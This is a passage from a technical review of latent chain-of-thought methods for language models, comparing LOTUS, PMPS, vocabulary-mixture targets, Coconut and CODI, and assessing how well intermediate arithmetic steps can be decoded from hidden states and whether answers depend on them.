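LOTUS has the strongest results of the four methods here. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for written steps and 62.3% for CODI with SIM-CoT's loss. The reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds per problem instead of 339. When the solutions were full sentences and the rows were twice as long, LOTUS scored 68.1%, compared with 68.4% for written steps. Like Coconut, LOTUS uses a staged curriculum.

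The width of the rows matters a good deal:

| Positions per step | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 5 | 67.5% |
| 10 | 68.4% |
| 25 | 70.0% |

LOTUS cuts each step off at the end of its row, so a row with one position has only the step's first token as its target. Judging by the decoded rows, this token is usually the double bracket that opens an equation. The one-position result of 49.7% is lower than the 63.3% of a full-width grid with no step targets, so the uninformative target may be partly responsible, and the result doesn't show that one vector can't hold a step.

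Fan and colleagues are also the only group of the four to test the pairing position by position. On the GSM8K test problems, the most likely token in a cell was the intended one 70.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% without the step loss. Some intended tokens are brackets and equals signs, which are easier to guess than numbers, so the score may be inflated. But requiring an exact match can also be too strict. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and then 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution has two steps, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. LOTUS's first three rows begin with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The reasoning is right, but both reference results appear one row late because LOTUS adds 3 and 4 first. The fourth row begins with the false equation 18 × 2 = 18, which a reader of the grid would need to know is filler.

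In one of Fan and colleagues' controls, training with the step loss alone produced the intended token in only 9.1% of cells, even though that loss directly trains this prediction. They take this as a sign that the answer loss helps the rows fit together. Another possible cause is that they chose checkpoints by answer accuracy, which may be a poor way to select a model that never trained on answers.

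### Learning the pairing during training

Li and colleagues argue that any fixed pairing of hidden states with reasoning steps is too rigid. Their Prototype-Mediated Process Supervision (PMPS) keeps CODI's teacher and student roles. It uses the teacher's hidden state at every token of the written solution as a target and distributes these targets across the student's states.

The sharing goes through prototypes, which are learned vectors that act like categories. GPT-2 has six latent states and 24 prototypes. A small network scores each latent state and each teacher state against all prototypes, and a balancing procedure turns the scores into soft assignments in which every prototype gets about equal use. A latent state might belong 70% to one prototype and 30% to another. A teacher state and a latent state with similar assignments then count as a match. For teacher token $j$, the weight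 on latent state $i$ is

$$A_{ji} \propto \exp\left(\frac{a_j \cdot b_i}{\tau} - \alpha\,(u_j - v_i)^2\right)$$

where $a_j$ and $b_i$ are the two assignments, $\tau$ is a constant, and $u_j$ and $v_i$ are relative positions from 0 (start) to 1 (end). The loss asks the matched latent states to predict each teacher token's assignment, and vice versa.

The term with $\alpha$ is the ordering prior, which favours matches between the early states and the early text and shrinks to zero during training. For GPT-2, $\alpha$ starts at 2, which makes the prior weak. PMPS, like CODI, drops the last step, so the teacher's text for Carmen has ten tokens, and the 30 is the fifth, at $u = 0.44$. The prior leaves the weight on $L_3$ almost unchanged and multiplies the weight on $L_6$ by 0.54. So even at the start of training, the last state can match the crossword result if their assignments are similar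 enough.

PMPS uses only tokens and their positions, so it also works on solutions without marked steps. A solution with more steps than states needs no special treatment, because one state can match several parts of the text. On the harder MATH problems, PMPS scored 11.0% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 8.8% for CODI and 21.0% for written steps. However, this flexibility makes a particular step harder to find. The weights depend on what a latent state already resembles, so once the prior is gone, nothing in the loss discourages $L_1$ from specialising in the sudokus.

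On GSM8K, PMPS raised GPT-2's accuracy to 44.4%, from 40.9% for CODI and 42.1% for SIM-CoT in the same set-up. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, its lead over SIM-CoT was only half a point. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| GPT-2 version | GSM8K | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full PMPS | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| No ordering prior | 43.8% | 49.2% |
| No prototypes, direct soft matching | 41.7% | 46.5% |

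They consider the prior necessary, but on GSM8K it adds only about seven correct answers out of 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance. The version in the last row still lets states and text match freely, but it did slightly worse than SIM-CoT's rigid pairing. The gain therefore seems to come from the prototypes rather than from flexible pairing itself, perhaps because using them evenly keeps the states different from one another.

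Li and colleagues show a few decoded examples in which the intermediate results appear in $L_2$ and $L_4$, but they don't measure where the steps end up. They also caution that such readings don't establish a one-to-one mapping to written steps.

### Targets made from mixtures of words

*Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*, by Deng and colleagues, starts from a different complaint about the latent loop. They found that last-layer hidden states and token embeddings have entirely different distributions, so a model that receives its own hidden state as input is processing a kind of vector it never met in pretraining. They therefore restrict latent states to weighted averages of word embeddings. This requires a target mixture for each state, which a separate encoder produces in the first of two training stages:

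1. The program cuts the written solution into segments, either of a fixed number of tokens or by grouping related thoughts, and puts a special token after each.
2. The encoder reads the question and the solution. An attention mask keeps each special token from seeing anything that comes after it.
3. The language-model head converts the encoder's hidden state at the $i$-th special token into probabilities $\alpha_{i,v}$ over the vocabulary. The latent state is the mixture $z_i = \sum_v \alpha_{i,v}\, e_v$, where $e_v$ is the embedding of word $v$.
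4. A decoder has to write the rest of the solution and the answer from the question and the mixtures so far.

The second stage removes the encoder, and the model learns to produce the same probabilities from the question alone. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v \alpha_{i,v}\log(\alpha_{i,v}/q_{i,v})$, where $q_i$ is the model's own prediction, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Language models already predict distributions over words, so this should be easier than matching an arbitrary point in 768 dimensions.

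The mixtures follow the order of the written solution, and a longer solution gets more of them, so the states don't run out. But the pairing between states and steps is looser than the segments suggest. $z_1$ comes after the crossword equation, but it is trained to help write the text that follows, as in Coconut's curriculum. A mixture with most of its weight on 5 and 8 could help more with that than one that represents 10 × 3 = 30. A plain mixture also can't record the order of its words. MUX, a related method described by Fan and colleagues, weights the words in its targets by their position in the step.

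Deng and colleagues measure how removing their attention masks affects accuracy, and they use separate metrics for how much the states compress one line of reasoning and how many lines they hold. None of these measurements tests whether a given state contains a given segment. The claim that the method matches written reasoning depends on the baseline. Deng and colleagues' baseline with written steps scored 49.4% on GSM8K. When Li and colleagues reran the method on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 48.8%, but their own baseline with written steps scored 63.0%.

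### Does a better pairing explain better accuracy?

Next to each other, the GSM8K results seem to favour the most rigid scheme.

| Method | What determines the pairing | Model | Accuracy | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking States | Earliest point in the question | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| LOTUS | Fixed grid of steps and tokens | Llama 1B | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| | | Llama 3B | 70.0% | 71.5% |
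| PMPS | Learned soft matching | Llama 1B | 56.6% | 63.0% |
| | | Llama 3B | 63.5% | 71.3% |
| Vocabulary mixtures (rerun) | Consecutive segments | Llama 1B | 48.8% | 63.0% |

The comparison is not a fair test of the pairings because LOTUS has 150 latent positions and updates all of the model's weights, while PMPS has six to eight states and trains only small add-on matrices. The written-reasoning baselines also differ. LOTUS's 57.3% is only 1.1 points below a baseline of 58.4%, but 5.7 points below the 63.0% that Li and colleagues got from a model of the same size. Even without step targets, LOTUS reached 63.3% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, about the same as PMPS with its full loss.

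Adding the step targets raised accuracy from 63.3% to 70.0%. This is good evidence that targets help, but it doesn't establish that step 1 has to be in row 1. A direct test would keep the grid and the targets but change which row is trained on which step, for example by reversing the order. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the order of the rows would matter only to an overseer who wants to read them. None of the four groups reports such an experiment.

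## Can the intended steps be read back out of the hidden states?

The intended steps can often be read out of the hidden states of small models that solve grade-school arithmetic. The latent loop skips the language-model head, but researchers can apply the head to a latent state to see which tokens score highest, a method called vocabulary projection or the "logit lens". Dilgren and Wiegreffe used it on four Coconut and CODI models. They found a complete worked solution among the highest-ranked tokens for 65% to 93% of the problems that a model answered correctly, when they also counted numbers from the question.

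It is harder to tell how much of such a solution comes from the latent states, because the question already determines most of the solution and a capable decoder can do some of the arithmetic itself.

### Carmen's solution in the top tokens

The Coconut model based on GPT-2 answers Carmen's problem correctly. It produces six latent vectors, two for each written step, and then one more hidden state, which the closing marker replaces. These are the tokens that Dilgren and Wiegreffe read from each:

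| Hidden state | Intended step | Three highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 10 × 3 = 30 | answer marker, 3, 10 |
| $c_2$ | 10 × 3 = 30 | 30, 30, 20 |
| $c_3$ | 5 × 8 = 40 | end marker, full stop, "whereas" |
| $c_4$ | 5 × 8 = 40 | answer marker, 5, 8 |
| $c_5$ | 30 + 40 = 70 | 40, 40, 44 |
| $c_6$ | 30 + 40 = 70 | answer marker, 30, end marker |
| next state | none | 70, 70, 74 |

(Some numbers appear twice because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a number with and without a space before it.)

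All the numbers in the solution can be decoded in a sensible order, but only the crossword step is entirely in the position where the curriculum would put it. The sudoku result, 40, appears one vector late, in the pair that replaced the final sum, and the 70 appears only after the last latent vector. An overseer who looked for the 40 in $c_3$ and $c_4$ would find the numbers to multiply but not their product.

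Cywiński and colleagues, as cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, found that a Llama-based CODI model solving three-step problems stores the first two intermediate results in its third and fifth latent vectors.

### Searching for a complete solution

To go beyond single examples, Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated the reading with a search that works backwards from the answer:

1. Check that the correct answer, 70, is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model answers.
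2. Look for the numbers that produce it, 30 and 40, among the top ten tokens of earlier states.
3. For each number found, look for its own operands in states that are earlier still: 10 and 3 before the 30, and 5 and 8 before the 40.
4. Count the solution as found if every number turns up.

The search ignores operators, which rarely appear in these models' projections. A looser version also accepts operands from the question, so for Carmen's problem only the 30 and the 40 must come from the latent states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran both versions only on arithmetic because their models hardly needed latent states for the logic puzzles.

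These are the results for the two GPT-2 models, as a share of the problems that each answered correctly or incorrectly:

| What the search looks for | Coconut, correct | Coconut, wrong | CODI, correct | CODI, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's solution, all numbers in the states | 54% | 19% | 5% | 2% |
| Any known solution, all numbers in the states | 65% | 24% | 8% | 4% |
| Any known solution, question numbers allowed | 93% | 36% | 71% | 24% |
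| Best of five solutions to other problems, question numbers allowed | 7% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

The two models based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama resemble the GPT-2 version of CODI. For these three models, the rate for correct answers was between 65% and 71% when numbers from the question were allowed, and between 8% and 17% when they weren't. Their latent states seem to contain intermediate results but not the numbers from the question, at least not in a form that the head can read.

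The fourth row is a control that searches for solutions borrowed from other problems. If ten tokens per state were enough to find almost anything, the search would often find these too, but it rarely does. However, the control is weak. A borrowed solution usually has a different final answer, which the search must find first, and most of its operands aren't in the question. Many borrowed solutions therefore probably fail for reasons unrelated to the latent states.

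A harder control would recombine the question's own numbers. Suppose someone mixed up Carmen's puzzles and calculated 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15. Both wrong products also appear in the top ten tokens, 80 in $c_4$ and 15 in $c_1$. If the search allows question numbers, only the absence of the final sum, 95, at the answer position would rule out this solution. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the looser version of the search can find steps the model didn't take.

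The gap between correct and wrong answers also comes partly from the search method. For a wrong answer, the search fails immediately unless the correct answer is among the top ten candidates, which was true for 46.5% of Coconut's wrong answers and 49.9% of CODI's. Among those problems, the search found a solution about 77% of the time for Coconut and 48% for CODI, much closer to the 93% and 71% for correct answers.

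In one of these cases, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The Coconut model's states contain the correct first result, 40, but the model answers 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, is the sixth-ranked token at the answer position.

The search can also miss a solution that is there. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, and then adds 46. The Coconut model's states contain 36, 40 and 46 but no 76, so it probably added all three at once. Projection also reads only one token at a time, so it handles decimals, percentages and long numbers badly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore call their rates a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. But the 80 and the 15 in Carmen's problem suggest that false matches also affect the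 rates, so they may not be a lower bound.

The recovery rate falls as solutions get longer. With question numbers allowed, Coconut's rate was 99% for two-step problems, 95% for three steps, 79% for four and 38% for five. CODI's fell from 85% at two steps to 20% at five. The five-step figures come from only 13 and 20 problems, but the decline starts before five steps.

### Finding a solution without knowing it

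The backward search needs a known solution, which an overseer wouldn't normally have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method builds candidate steps from the states and tests each one by altering the question. In their example, which the Llama-based CODI model answered correctly, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out.

The top whole number in the third latent vector is 17, so the method assumes that this is the result of a step. Two calculations with the question's numbers give 17, and changing one number at a time distinguishes between them:

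| Change to the question | 22 + 5 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Top number in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The subtraction passes all three tests and the other calculation passes one. The method repeats this for the other states, then works back from the model's answer to assemble a full solution: 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390.

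Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to 460 test problems in which every number is a single token and none repeats. For Coconut with GPT-2, they found a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure is the most informative, because requiring only one pass would also have verified the wrong calculation in Ali's problem. The Llama-based Coconut model scored up to 49 percentage points lower than the GPT-2 one, while the two CODI models differed by at most 8 points.

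The rate for Coconut with GPT-2 was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it fails. Another possible reason is that the method considers only correct arithmetic. If a model multiplies 10 by 3 and gets 33, the method may find no calculation that explains the 33, even though the model attempted the right step.

This is better evidence than a match with a known solution, because a number that is among the top ten tokens by chance is unlikely to change correctly three times. It shows that the state changes with the question as the intended step would, but not that the model's answer depends on the state.

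### A decoder that measures information

A top-ten list either contains a number or doesn't. Chen and colleagues wanted a continuous measure, and their Unified Latent Probe estimates the mutual information between a latent state and its written step, $I(L_t; S_t) = H(S_t) - H(S_t \mid L_t)$. Nobody can directly calculate the second term, the uncertainty that remains once the state is known, for vectors with 768 dimensions, so Chen and colleagues train a decoder $q$ to predict the step from the state. If $p$ is the true distribution of steps given a state, the decoder's expected loss is

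$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(S_t \mid L_t)] = H(S_t \mid L_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the decoder's prediction. It is never negative, so the loss is at least $H(S_t \mid L_t)$, and therefore

$$I(L_t; S_t) \ge H(S_t) - \text{loss}$$

Suppose a step has 16 equally likely results, so $H(S_t)$ is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. A decoder with a loss of 1 bit has in effect narrowed the 16 results down to two, so at least 4 − 1 = 3 bits are recoverable from the state. A better decoder might recover more. If the loss were 4 bits, the bound would be zero, either because the state contains nothing about the result or because this decoder can't read it.

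Chen and colleagues' main decoder is a pretrained GPT-2. It receives a latent state, passed through one linear layer, and then writes the step token by token, with the correct earlier tokens supplied. They froze the trained models, pooled their latent states and trained the decoder on all of them. As a check, they repeated this with a small transformer and with a plain two-layer network:

| Training of the probed model | Accuracy | Loss, two-layer network | Loss, small transformer |
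|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum and reconstruction | 34.9% | 1.310 | 0.375 |
| Curriculum | 31.2% | 1.755 | 0.722 |
| Answers only and reconstruction | 18.2% | 1.806 | 0.775 |
| Answers only | 18.3% | 1.861 | 0.824 |
| Answers only and embedding matching | 13.1% | 2.145 | 1.049 |
| Curriculum and embedding matching | 23.2% | 2.194 | 1.097 |

All three decoders rank the models in the same order, but the size of the loss depends on the decoder's architecture. Switching from the two-layer network to the transformer lowers the loss by at least 0.9 for every model, while the best and worst training methods differ by only 0.7 with the transformer.

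The losses also can't go straight into the formula, because they are averages per token and the formula needs totals per step. In natural-log units, which are standard for such losses, 0.375 per token is about 1.9 for a five-token equation, or 2.7 bits. Calculating the amount of information also requires $H(S_t)$, which Chen and colleagues don't estimate. They note that it is the same for every model, so the models can be ranked without it.

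Chen and colleagues also find that the loss rises from $L_1$ to $L_6$ with every training method, most steeply without reconstruction. They call this "information decay" and attribute it to small errors that build up because nothing corrects the latent states along the way. But the rising loss isn't enough to show this, because later steps may simply be harder to predict. They often combine earlier results instead of numbers from the question, and very few problems have as many as six steps. If the entropy $H(S_t)$ also rises along the chain, the loss can rise even when the latent states lose no information.

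The set-up fits their explanation poorly in another way. According to the paper's appendix, the model has the correct earlier steps as text in its input when the researchers extract the state for step $t$. For the final sum in Carmen's problem, it could read the 30 and the 40 directly. Errors in earlier latent states should therefore matter much less, and the probe doesn't measure what the states contain when the model reasons on its own.

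### What the state adds to the question

The latent loop is deterministic, so a latent state contains nothing new for someone with the model's input and unlimited computing power:

$$I(L_t; S_t \mid x) = 0$$

where $x$ is the question, plus any earlier steps the model received as text. This is true even when the state decodes perfectly. An ideal decoder could calculate 10 × 3 = 30 from Carmen's question, or from a state that merely copied the 10 and the 3. So a low probe loss doesn't establish that the model has worked out the step.

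A good latent state makes information easier to access. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) makes this idea precise. In its opening example, an intercepted message containing an opponent's encrypted plans has high mutual information with the plans but is useless to anyone who can't break the code. The paper therefore defines usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of decoders $\mathcal{V}$ can extract. Processing can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with information theory because a computed feature adds no new information but makes existing information more usable.

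*Data Checklist* also describes a conditional version, which is the appropriate measure here:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(L_t \to S_t \mid x) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S_t \mid x) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S_t \mid x, L_t)$$

Each term on the right is the lowest loss that any decoder in the family can reach with the given input. The first term is the baseline, where the decoder sees only the question. The following example uses made-up losses and the same 16 possible results as before. If a weak decoder has a loss of 3 bits with the question alone and 1 bit with both the question and the state, the state adds 2 usable bits. A strong decoder that can do the arithmetic might have a loss of 1.1 bits with the question alone and 1 bit with both, so the same state adds only 0.1 usable bits.

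Chen and colleagues don't report a question-only baseline, so part of the difference between their models could come from how well the latent states copy the question's numbers. A fair baseline would train the same decoder on the question, or on a hidden state from a model that answers in a single pass.

Another remedy tests how much a decoder can learn by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) does this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state. In the control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on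 the real task.

For latent states, a control task could assign each pair of numbers an arbitrary "product", such as 17 for 10 and 3. If a decoder learned these as easily as real products, its success on real products would not be evidence that the state contains them.

Control tasks are harder to interpret when the probe is a language model, as in Chen and colleagues' main experiment. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a language-model probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations can't help a probe learn random labels. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring how compactly the labels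 can be encoded using the hidden states, which also accounts for how much effort the probe needs.

Position can also inflate a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain will restore a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state is. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.263 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The same shuffle would be a useful control for latent reasoning. If a decoder trained on shuffled first steps did almost as well as one trained on the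 real ones, both would mostly have learned what first steps tend to look like.

The comparison between training methods is also biased towards models trained with a reconstruction loss. These models were trained to make their states readable to a GPT-2 decoder and then tested with a GPT-2 decoder, so their low loss partly reflects that the training achieved its own objective. The two-layer network also recovers the steps more easily from these states, which makes the bias somewhat less of a concern. But that result can't show that more readable states are better for reasoning.

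### Does accuracy depend on decodability?

Chen and colleagues claim that reasoning ability is "strictly bounded" by the information in the latent chain. Their evidence, the relationship between probe loss and accuracy in the six GPT-2 models above, is weaker than this wording suggests.

The model trained with the curriculum and embedding matching has the highest loss of the six models, but its accuracy is the third highest. It scores 23.2%, compared with 18.3% for answer-only training, whose states are easier to decode. Across the six models, the rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy is 0.6. If loss and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong in the predicted direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

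Even a perfect correlation between decodability and accuracy wouldn't show that one causes the other, because the two most accurate models both used the curriculum, which could improve each separately. On ProntoQA, the true-or-false logic task, the curriculum raised accuracy and lowered the probe loss from 0.546 to 0.434. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut models gave almost the same answers on this task without any latent states, so the extra information in the states probably didn't cause the gain in accuracy.

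Results from other models contradict the claim more directly. Of the four models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched, Coconut with GPT-2 has the highest recovery rate, 93%, and the lowest accuracy, 33.1%. CODI with Llama is the most accurate, at 56.0%, with a recovery rate of at most 71%. Recovery from the top ten tokens is a different measure from probe loss, and it may understate what the Llama-based CODI model's states contain, because covering 90% of the probability takes about 5,000 tokens in that model, whereas ten are enough in the other three. Still, the evidence supports the conclusion that some training methods improve both accuracy and readability, but it doesn't show that hard-to-read states limit a model's accuracy.

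### Where the steps disappear in longer chains

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoid several of these problems by using a simpler task and weaker probes. They trained CODI on chains of the form

$$s_t = s_{t-1} \cdot x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

starting from $s_1 = x_1$. With the inputs 4, 9 and 6, the chain is 4, then 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, then 37 × 6 + 1 = 223, which leaves 23 after division by 50. This is a two-hop problem, with 37 as the only intermediate value. Unlike Carmen's problem, it specifies one sequence of intermediate values, so there is much less doubt about what the states should contain.

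The standard model has three layers and six latent vectors. Besides vocabulary projection, Liang and Pan used linear probes, which choose among the 50 possible values with a single matrix and so have little capacity to do the modular arithmetic themselves. They tested the probes on held-out problems, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

On two-hop problems, the linear probe recovered the intermediate value almost perfectly from all six latent vectors. The last input, 6 in the example, was mostly absent from those vectors. Attention carried it directly to the end of the latent phase and the answer position, where the model combined it with the 37. So CODI computed the intended intermediate value, but it spread that value over six vectors and did the final step only at the end.

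To find out which of the six copies affected the answer, Liang and Pan changed the second input, which usually made the answer wrong, then replaced one hidden state with its counterpart from the original run. Replacing the state at the opening marker could restore every answer. Replacing the first latent vector restored about 80% and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, but replacing the later vectors restored none. The 37 can therefore be read from vectors whose replacement doesn't change the answer. This doesn't prove that the later vectors are useless, because the altered value could still reach the answer position from the earlier ones.

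As the chains get longer, the intermediate values disappear from view:

| Hops | Intermediate values that are usually readable |
|---|---|
| 2 | the only one |
| 3 | both, the first early in the latent phase and the second near its end |
| 4 or more | only the last, or sometimes the last two |

At three hops, some training runs already showed only the second value. The pattern seen at four hops continued up to 31 hops. On 31-hop chains, Liang and Pan varied the number of latent vectors from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from 2 to 7, but the earlier values still didn't appear reliably.

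They attribute this to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 turns 50 possible values into only five, so most of the information about earlier steps is lost. About 59% of the possible inputs merge values to some degree. A model can therefore often calculate the last intermediate value from a few recent inputs and ignore the rest of the chain. When the modulus is prime, no values merge and every input matters. With a modulus of 41, the last intermediate value was no longer readable either, and CODI's accuracy was 8.7%, compared with 100% for a model that writes out its steps.

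| Modulus | CODI | Written steps | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 8.7% | 100.0% | 5.4% |
| 47 (prime) | 8.3% | 90.9% | 2.1% |
| 46 | 16.7% | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| 48 | 91.1% | 100.0% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 44.0% | 100.0% | 25.8% |

Liang and Pan describe a sharp split between prime and other moduli. The split is less clear in accuracy, since CODI also does badly with modulus 46, even though multiplying by any even number then maps different values to the same result. The general explanation, that CODI works best when the task doesn't require it to retain early inputs, is still convincing. The linear probe results may slightly exaggerate the pattern, because they cover only problems that the model answered correctly. In long chains, these are probably the problems where early inputs matter least.

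With three layers and a modulus of 50, the single-pass model's intermediate values each became readable at the position of the next input, even though it was trained only on answers. It showed more of the intended steps than CODI did on long chains, but scored 25.8% to CODI's 44.0%. The pattern disappeared in a model with five layers.

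## Does the answer depend on the hidden states?

Even when a decoder can read a correct step from a latent state, the model may not use that state to reach its answer. Researchers test this by removing or overwriting latent states and checking whether the answer changes. On logic puzzles, most latent reasoning models give almost the same answers without any latent states. The states matter more on arithmetic, but it is hard to say how much, because some common interventions disrupt a model so badly that it would fail whether or not it was reasoning with the state.

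### What an intervention can show

In the Coconut model that solves Carmen's problem, the second latent vector, $c_2$, decodes to 30. Researchers can test in several ways whether the model's answer depends on $c_2$.

| Intervention | What happens to $c_2$ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | The closing marker comes after $c_1$, so $c_2$ never exists | The model may never have had to answer after so few states |
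| Zeros | A vector of 768 zeros takes its place | No real latent state looks like this |
| Average | The mean of $c_2$ over many problems takes its place | The mean keeps whatever all problems have in common |
| Noise | Random numbers change every entry | Weak noise may leave the 30 readable, and strong noise may disrupt everything that follows |
| Swap | The $c_2$ of another problem takes its place | The new state contradicts the question |

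The results are easiest to interpret when the answer doesn't change. If the model still answers 70 after a drastic replacement of $c_2$, it evidently didn't need that vector. If the answer changes to 65, the model may have lost the crossword time, or the replacement may have been so unusual an input that it disrupted later computation.

A model may still use a state even if overwriting it leaves the answer unchanged, because another state may hold the same number, as in Liang and Pan's two-step problems. Overwriting one vector at a time can therefore make each one look unnecessary even if the model needs at least one of them.

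*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares six replacements for a state $h_t$:

$$0, \quad \mu, \quad \mu_t, \quad h_t + \sigma\varepsilon, \quad \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \quad \mu_t + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all latent states, $\mu_t$ is the average at position $t$, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its size. In a Llama-based CODI model, the positions that mattered most were largely the same for every replacement, but the number of changed answers differed. The paper uses zeros for its main experiments because they need no tuning. This is reasonable for comparing positions, but the counts of changed answers are specific to zeros, which the paper acknowledges are unnatural in its limitations.

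### Stopping early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker after zero to five latent states and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six, to find the fewest states after which the answer no longer changes. Suppose a model answers Carmen's problem with 40, 70, 65, 70, 70, 70 and 70 after zero to six states. The answer first matches the final one after one state but is stable only from three, so the model needs three of its six states, or 50%. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole steps instead.

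| Task | Base model | Written steps needed | Coconut states needed | CODI states needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| | Llama 1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| | Llama 1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| ProntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| | Llama 1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic tasks, the latent models need almost none of their states, while the explicit reasoners need 47% to 98% of their written steps. Chance can't explain the latent models' result, because both tasks offer two options, and a model that guessed without its states would disagree about half the time with the answer it gives with all its states. The unfamiliar input doesn't undermine the result either, because these models gave the same answers despite it.

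On arithmetic, Coconut with GPT-2 needs about four of its six states on average, though the number varies widely between problems. The Llama version needs between one and two and gains little accuracy from them, scoring 35.7% compared with 30.1% for a Llama model that answers in a single pass.

On arithmetic, latent and written reasoning differ on this measure partly because the last written equation usually contains the answer, so cutting it removes the number that the model would otherwise copy. The measure also includes wrong answers. A model that settles on the wrong answer of 65 for Carmen's problem without any latent states counts as needing none, although it might have needed them to get the problem right.

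### One model, three ways to answer

Differences in training could explain why latent models outscore single-pass models on ProsQA, even if the task doesn't require latent states. With GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut model scored 98.0% and their single-pass model 76.0%. But the Coconut model was also trained on written solutions, unlike the single-pass model, and for 50 epochs instead of 25.

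To remove these differences, Dilgren and Wiegreffe adopted a control from Cywiński and colleagues. They trained one model to answer in all three modes, with a loss for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}$$

The CODI version adds its usual alignment term. Markers after the question select the mode, so all three modes share the same weights and training data.

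| Latent method and base model | Task | Single pass | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | Arithmetic | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| | ProsQA | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | Arithmetic | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| | ProsQA | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | Arithmetic | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| | ProsQA | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| CODI, Llama 1B | Arithmetic | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |
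| | ProsQA | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

With Coconut and GPT-2, the 22-point advantage on ProsQA disappears because the single-pass mode improves to 94.2%. The gaps on ProntoQA are at most 0.3 points. This agrees with Hao and colleagues' control runs, in which the curriculum worked on ProsQA even without latent states. Therefore, latent models seem to do well on these puzzles because of what they learn from the written solutions in training.

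The arithmetic results need more caution, because joint training lowers accuracy in latent mode. Coconut with GPT-2 scores 33.1% when trained only for latent reasoning but 22.1% in the three-mode model. CODI with Llama falls from 56.0% to 33.7%. Training the model to answer directly may lead it to do the same in latent mode, so results from the three-mode model probably understate how much the hidden states contribute in a model trained only for latent reasoning.

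Latent reasoning added 4.9 points to the score of Cywiński and colleagues' version of the Llama-based CODI model, but lowered the score of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version by 2.4. Both results are far below the 24.7-point advantage that Shen and colleagues reported when comparing separately trained models. Cywiński and colleagues also overwrote the intermediate results in CODI's latent states and, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, confirmed that the model needs them for its performance. These states therefore contribute to the model's performance, but comparing it with a separately trained single-pass model can greatly overstate how much.

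### Removing the states under weak and strong supervision

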